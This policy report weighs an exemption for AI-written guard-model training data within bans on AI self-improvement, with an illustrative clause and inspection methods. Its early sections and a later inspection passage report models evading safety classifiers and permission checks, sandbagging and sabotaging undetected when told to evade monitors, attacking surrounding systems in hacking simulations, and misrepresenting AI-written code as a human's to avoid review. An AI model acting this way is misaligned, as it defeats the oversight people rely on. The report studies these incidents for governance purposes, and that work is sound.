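Filtering users' requests does little to reassure people whose main fear is that humans will lose control of AI. OpenAI treats malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions as separate dangers, and notes that the second also exists during development, before the public has access. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with cyber guards set to block a wide range of borderline requests. In the accompanying *System Card*, it also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and better misuse filters would not have changed that estimate.

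A model may also interfere with its own safeguards. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's internal use and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. Still, a separate guard offers less protection if the model can get around it.

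Some guards monitor the model instead of the user. OpenAI runs classifiers that read Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model to behave well as the main defence and monitoring as an extra layer. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

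Astra seems less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave, however. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation, where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Neither model had its usual cyber safeguards.

A drafter worried about losing control of AI might value this kind of monitor more than a misuse filter. But the argument that guards enable progress also applies more strongly to monitors, because a company with a reliable one could give its most capable model wider access inside its own laboratory and longer tasks, including work on the model's successor.

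## How an exemption could be worded and checked

A limited search found no published source that proposes exempting AI-written guard data from a ban on AI improving AI, so a drafter would have no existing text to adapt. The exemption could depend on the purpose of the work, the model that the data trains, what that model outputs, or how closely people supervise the process. Each criterion works for a simple guard but leads to the wrong result for some other system, either by exempting AI-written data that improves a general-purpose model or by refusing to exempt data that changes only a narrow filter.

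### Four ways to draw the line

A rule based on purpose would exempt any use of AI to make AI safer. It would cover ThinkSafe, which is clearly meant for safety but trains a chatbot on its own writing and made one version better at reasoning. It would not cover a small filter that finds fake reviews for a shopping site, because few people would call that AI safety. Yet the filter is as narrow as a classifier that guards against chemical weapons, and no more useful for building a better chatbot.

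The separation test depends on what is being trained. It would let a developer train a model like gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on AI-written data and then use it to replace the old chatbot. Read strictly, it would exclude from the exemption a guard built as an adapter on the chatbot, even if the adapter is on only while checking messages and never affects an answer.

A rule based on output would exempt any model that returns only a verdict or a score. A model that grades solutions to programming problems returns only a number, and a developer can use that number as the reward when training a chatbot to program. The exemption would cover this, even though it is one of the most direct ways for one AI to improve another. It would not cover a safety classifier for a health chatbot that adds a sentence explaining which rule a message broke, even though the explanation would help users challenge mistaken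 refusals.

The last option is to permit any AI-written data as long as a person approves each round. A manager could then keep approving a chatbot's work on its own successor's training data, which is close to the main thing these bans are supposed to prevent. The rule could also delay urgent repairs. If software retrained a safety classifier overnight to stop a new jailbreak, the fix would have to wait until a person approved it, even though only the classifier had changed.

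Combining the four rules removes most of the wrong exemptions. ThinkSafe fails the object rule, and gpt-oss-safeguard fails the output rule because it writes out its reasoning. The programming grader is harder to exclude because it is a separate model, it returns only a score, and a person could approve every round. If its developer described it as a check for insecure code, it might pass the purpose rule too. Excluding it requires a rule about how the scores are used.

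### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report, and its numbers are placeholders. It drops the purpose rule and adds limits on reuse and computing.

A developer may use an AI system to write, rewrite or label training data for a guard model if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The guard project leaves frozen every weight that is active when the guarded model answers users, including the weights in adapters. The developer files a fingerprint of those weights before generating data and again when the guard enters service.
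2. The guard can return only a score, a verdict or a reason from a fixed list. The developer removes any part that would let it write other text.
3. Nobody uses the data, or the guard's scores, verdicts or logs, to train a general model, to reward one or to choose its training data. A general model is any model that is not itself a guard under this clause.
4. The generator's weights stay fixed. After three rounds of generating data and retraining the guard, the developer stops until a named person has reviewed the results and approved up to three more.
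5. People write the policy. In each round, people also label a random sample of at least 1,000 examples without seeing the AI's labels, and the developer records how often the two agree. In an emergency, the guard may enter service first if people finish the sample within 72 hours.
6. All the guard training that one developer does in a year uses no more than 10²² FLOP.

A developer that cannot show it has met a condition loses the exemption for that guard.

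The first condition covers active weights so that a company can't use an adapter to get around it, but it allows an adapter that runs only while checking messages. A company that updates its chatbot for unrelated reasons would have to file a new fingerprint and a list of the data it used.

Most guards would not meet the second condition as built, because they are fine-tuned language models and can still write. The last layer of a language model typically scores 100,000 or more tokens. A developer could replace it with a layer that scores only a few verdicts. The health guard could still tell a user "this asks about changing a dose" if that reason were on the fixed list. Someone with a copy of the original last layer could put it back, so the change makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

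The third condition would burden developers the most. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, when the company's detection systems flag harmful outputs, its safeguards staff may work with the fine-tuning teams to update the reward models used in training. That seems a sensible way to fix a chatbot, but the clause would forbid it if the flags came from an exempt guard. It would also stop a developer from using the guard to remove dangerous documents from a successor model's training text. A legislature could allow these uses with a separate permission. If the guard clause itself allowed them whenever the purpose was safety, inspectors would have to judge purposes again.

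The computing cap is the reporting limit from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, applied to a year's total so that a developer can't avoid it by splitting one large run into many small ones. The cap would mainly stop a company from training a new general model from scratch and calling it a guard. It would still allow far more fine-tuning than most guards need.

American constitutional law also affects the wording. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in AI models but not their weights. (Scher is also the first author of the draft agreement.) They expect courts to treat a rule that classifies AI research as secret as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Licensing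 the development and release of models should be easier to defend.

For that reason, the illustrative clause restricts training but not publication. A company could still publish its guard's dataset, as the Allen Institute did with WildGuardMix. The third condition would then apply to anyone who trained a general model on it, though an American court couldn't do much about a developer in another country. The clause also has companies file records instead of waiting for permission, partly because Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

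### Five systems under the clause

| System | Does it qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled guard, such as Llama Guard | Yes, after a change to its last layer | People set every label. It needs the exemption only because a model wrote the answers in its training data. |
| Constitutional classifier | Yes, if people label the samples and its data and verdicts stay out of the chatbot's training | People write the constitution, the generator stays fixed and the guard returns scores. |
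| Activation probe | Yes, for one version of the chatbot | It has its own weights and returns only a score. The filed fingerprint identifies the chatbot it was made for. |
| General reasoner used as a guard, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | No | It writes free text and can apply almost any policy. |
| Adversarial training loop, such as Apple's | No | The guard's errors train the generator, which is a general language model. |

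The refusal to exempt the general reasoner is probably the most debatable, but such a guard needs an exemption less, because its operator can change the policy without any training.

Apple's loop could qualify if its developers redesigned it. They could keep the generator fixed, describe the guard's recent mistakes in the prompt and ask for similar examples, with people labelling a sample each time. The guard would still train on its own weak points, but the generator would not get better at writing attacks. This might work less well than retraining the generator, although reinforcement learning brought no clear benefit in Apple's experiment.

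An activation probe would create more paperwork than the others, because the company would need a new filing each time it fine-tuned its chatbot. That seems reasonable, since the company should recheck the probe each time anyway.

### What an inspector could check

Frozen weights are the easiest condition to verify. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common standard, the chance that a different file has the same fingerprint by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷. A model with eight billion two-byte weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can fingerprint in about a minute. The inspector can run the calculation on the company's own machines, so the weights never have to leave the building.

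A matching fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that the live system is using that file, so the inspector also has to examine the live system, including any adapters it loads. Harmless changes also alter the fingerprint, such as storing the same model less precisely to save memory, so each stored version needs its own.

The fingerprint also doesn't show where copies of the guard's data went. A company could leave its current chatbot untouched and train the next one on the entire dataset. To detect that, an inspector needs data logs, which list every file used in each training run along with its fingerprint. If the guard's dataset appears in the log for the new chatbot, the company has broken the third condition. But adding one blank line to a file changes its fingerprint, so the inspector would also have to search the text itself. A search for matching messages would have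 found WildGuardMix in Tulu 3's training data even though the developers had replaced the answers. It would probably miss messages that a language model had paraphrased.

The inspector could also plant evidence. Suppose the guard's training data includes 20 invented medicines, each with a name that the inspector picked at random from 1,000 made-up names. The inspector later gives the new chatbot the text that preceded each name and checks which of the 1,000 it considers most likely. A chatbot that never saw the data has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking the planted name first. The probability of getting three or more right by luck is roughly:

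(20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 0.000001

Three correct names would therefore be strong evidence that the data had leaked, but no correct names would be only weak evidence that it hadn't. A chatbot may not memorize a name that appears only once in its training data, and a careful developer might have found and deleted the invented medicines.

Scores leave fewer traces than text, because when a company uses the guard's score as a reward, none of the guard's training data appears in the chatbot's training data. The guard's access log might reveal this use, since reinforcement learning usually produces many answers to the same prompt, and real users rarely send the same question dozens of times in a minute. But the company could run a copy of the guard on another server without a log. Records of its chip use would help only if the training run was large enough to notice, and a 25-minute run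 like the earlier example would be easy to miss.

The human sample is good at measuring common mistakes. If 5 per cent of the AI's labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually put the figure within about 1.4 percentage points of that. It takes one person about 17 hours at a minute per example. It is much worse at finding rare problems. If someone has planted 100 bad examples among a million, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

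1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10 per cent

For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would need to read a sample of about 30,000, which would take 500 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would also miss at least 1,940 of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories. Inspectors could do better by sampling more heavily from the topics where a planted mistake would do the most harm.

They would also have to confirm that people did the labelling. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A record marked "checked by a person" is weak evidence if an AI agent can write it, so approvals should go through a system that the company's agents can't use.

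A dishonest company could also falsify its own logs, so people inside the company matter. *Article IX*, the verification article in the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes embedding auditors from an international agency in some high-risk organisations. These include projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and a guard team at a company that also trains frontier chatbots could easily fit that description. An auditor there could ask who copied a dataset and watch which servers call the guard. The draft also suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring the employment and whereabouts of people who have worked on restricted topics. Each government would set domestic penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

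Monitoring people works best when few have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. According to a note accompanying *Article IX*, the head of Amazon's AGI lab said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Many more people could reuse guard data, because fine-tuning a chatbot on an existing dataset is much easier. For this exemption, an auditor who can see the servers would probably be more useful than a register of researchers.

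The auditor's instructions matter too. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out a gap in the regulatory plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Its annual audits would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were fair. An auditor working under such a plan could approve a company's guard project even if the company's rules didn't cover reusing scores. Khan's remedies include specifying what a report must contain, when and where companies file it, and who settles disputes over redactions. Companies would also give the regulator a full, confidential version.

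Khan also argues that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement can't bind anyone until people agree on how to measure it. The illustrative clause avoids that term and depends on files, runs and signatures, which an inspector can at least look for.

### Methods that outlast the guard

The clause exempts a guard and its data but leaves open whether a new method for producing the data is exempt. The website's *Article VIII* would leave such questions to the treaty's Research Controls division, which could tell researchers what the restrictions cover and revise the definitions as conditions change. A guard developer could ask for a ruling before starting work, but the answer might later change.

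The November 2025 agreement's drafters acknowledge that this boundary is unsettled. When a reader asked online how a research ban could define its subject, one drafter replied that they didn't have good answers about the details of Article VIII. The drafter called the reader's own suggestions a reasonable first pass. One was to make researchers declare a specific task. Another was to ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and have it work well there.

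The copying test gives sensible results for guards. A finished health guard would be useless at chess or mathematics, so the test would permit it. HaloGuard's recipe of narrow topics and matched pairs might also produce good mathematics problems for training a chatbot, in which case the test would prohibit the recipe but still permit the guard. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as working well, and a company would have little reason to help find out whether its recipe does.

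### Anthropic's limits on Fable 5

Anthropic has already tried to specify what counts as frontier AI development, though for its own customers and not for a law. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with what it called frontier LLM development. Its three examples are building pretraining pipelines, building systems for training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers whose models may pose similar risks without similar safeguards, but is uncertain how severe that danger is.

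Those examples suggest that using Fable 5 to write data for a small guard is allowed. The company told Fortune (2026) that the limits "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". Its terms of service restrict much more. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, quotes a rule against using Claude to develop competing products, including training any AI models. A rival chatbot company that had Claude write its guard's training data might break that rule, even though Fable 5's classifiers would classify the request as harmless.

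At first, users would not know when the limits applied. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal signals or adding a small set of extra weights. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Researchers found the paragraph in the 319-page system card within hours, and many were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure seemed to be far more about Anthropic's competitive position than about safety. He asked why the company hadn't used a classifier that openly downgraded such requests. Within about two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would do roughly that. It now sends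 flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

The two versions enforce the same policy, but the illustrative clause would treat them differently. The extra weights in the first version would be active while Fable 5 answers, so training them on AI-written data would break the first condition. The second version uses a separate classifier to decide where a request goes, so it could qualify.

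In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly and raise fewer false alarms. After the change, one LessWrong commenter reported that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking possible mathematical errors in a machine-learning paper. Willison welcomed the new notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the limits altogether.

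The notices didn't make clear what counts as frontier development. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, points out that ordinary companies now train their own AI models. His small travel app has a reranker, a model that puts search results in a better order, and he is fine-tuning a type of model that was a frontier research project five years ago. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes the same problem in safety research. Its author asked friends in the field whether the limits would affect their work, and almost none could tell. A guard developer who needed help with a large training pipeline might not have been able to tell either.

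Anthropic has to infer what a customer is building from the words of a request. An inspector with access to a company's files could find out what it had trained, which makes the illustrative clause easier to apply to past work. Developers would still want to know in advance whether a project qualified. The definition of a guard could also become outdated, as "frontier" has.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, suggested a different rule: the laboratory with the top-ranked model would not be allowed to use it for frontier research, but everyone else would have access to it. Willison also quotes Howard's explanation that he doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, and is describing what a company that does want to slow it should accept. His rule removes the conflict of interest in Anthropic's approach, since the leader would restrain itself instead of its rivals. But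 rankings change often and depend on the test, and somebody would still have to decide whether building a safety classifier for the top model was frontier research.

### Abuse of the safety label

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). An exemption for safety data could attract the same criticism, because large AI companies would support it and would probably use it more than anyone else.

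Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technologies that companies present as protective can also help those companies avoid existing rules or influence future ones. One of their examples is synthetic data, which companies promote as good for privacy but which may also let them avoid the consent and copyright rules that apply to real people's data. Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as designed not to infringe copyright, but as much as 14 per cent of Firefly's training data may have come from Midjourney, another AI model, which had trained on real images.

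Companies can influence future rules by arguing for exemptions. Google argued that the European Union's AI Act should exempt open-source software, and the final law exempts much of it. Companies then had a reason to describe their models as open source, a term with no settled meaning. The term "guard model" could be stretched in the same way. If the label brought an exemption, a company might apply it to a model that grades programming work, or describe a chatbot's training data as guard-model data that it had reused.

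Yew and Judge treat whether these technologies protect people as a separate question. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to exempting anything a company calls safety work, but a weaker one to the illustrative clause, which doesn't depend on the company's purpose. The programming grader would lose its exemption as soon as its scores were used to train a chatbot, whatever the company called it. A company that built a guard for entirely selfish reasons could use the exemption if it met the conditions.

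That answer works only if the conditions are hard to get around, and a determined company would try. Yew and Judge compare such attempts to designing a product that does the same job as a patented one without infringing the patent. Staff could read what the guard had blocked and write new training examples for the chatbot by hand, which the clause doesn't clearly forbid. The company could also keep the software that generated the guard's data and use it for a chatbot once the ban ended, or in a country without one. Spreading a training run across many users' devices might make the computing cap harder to enforce.

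Companies could also try to weaken the conditions later. Khan warns that when a regulator can update its own standards, the most technically capable companies will have constant opportunities to influence it. One response would be to put the six conditions in the law itself and let the regulator tighten their numerical limits but not relax them. If the exemption also had an expiry date, companies would have to argue for it again, and their critics could use several years of inspection records.

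Refusing any exemption could also help the largest companies. If the law required all guard data to be written by people, Anthropic or Google could pay for it more easily than the developer of a small open guard could. The illustrative clause would cost a small developer much less, because fingerprints are nearly free and the human sample takes about 17 hours a round. Embedded auditors would cost far more, but a regulator could reserve them for companies that also train general models, since a developer that makes only guards has no chatbot of its own to train on the data.
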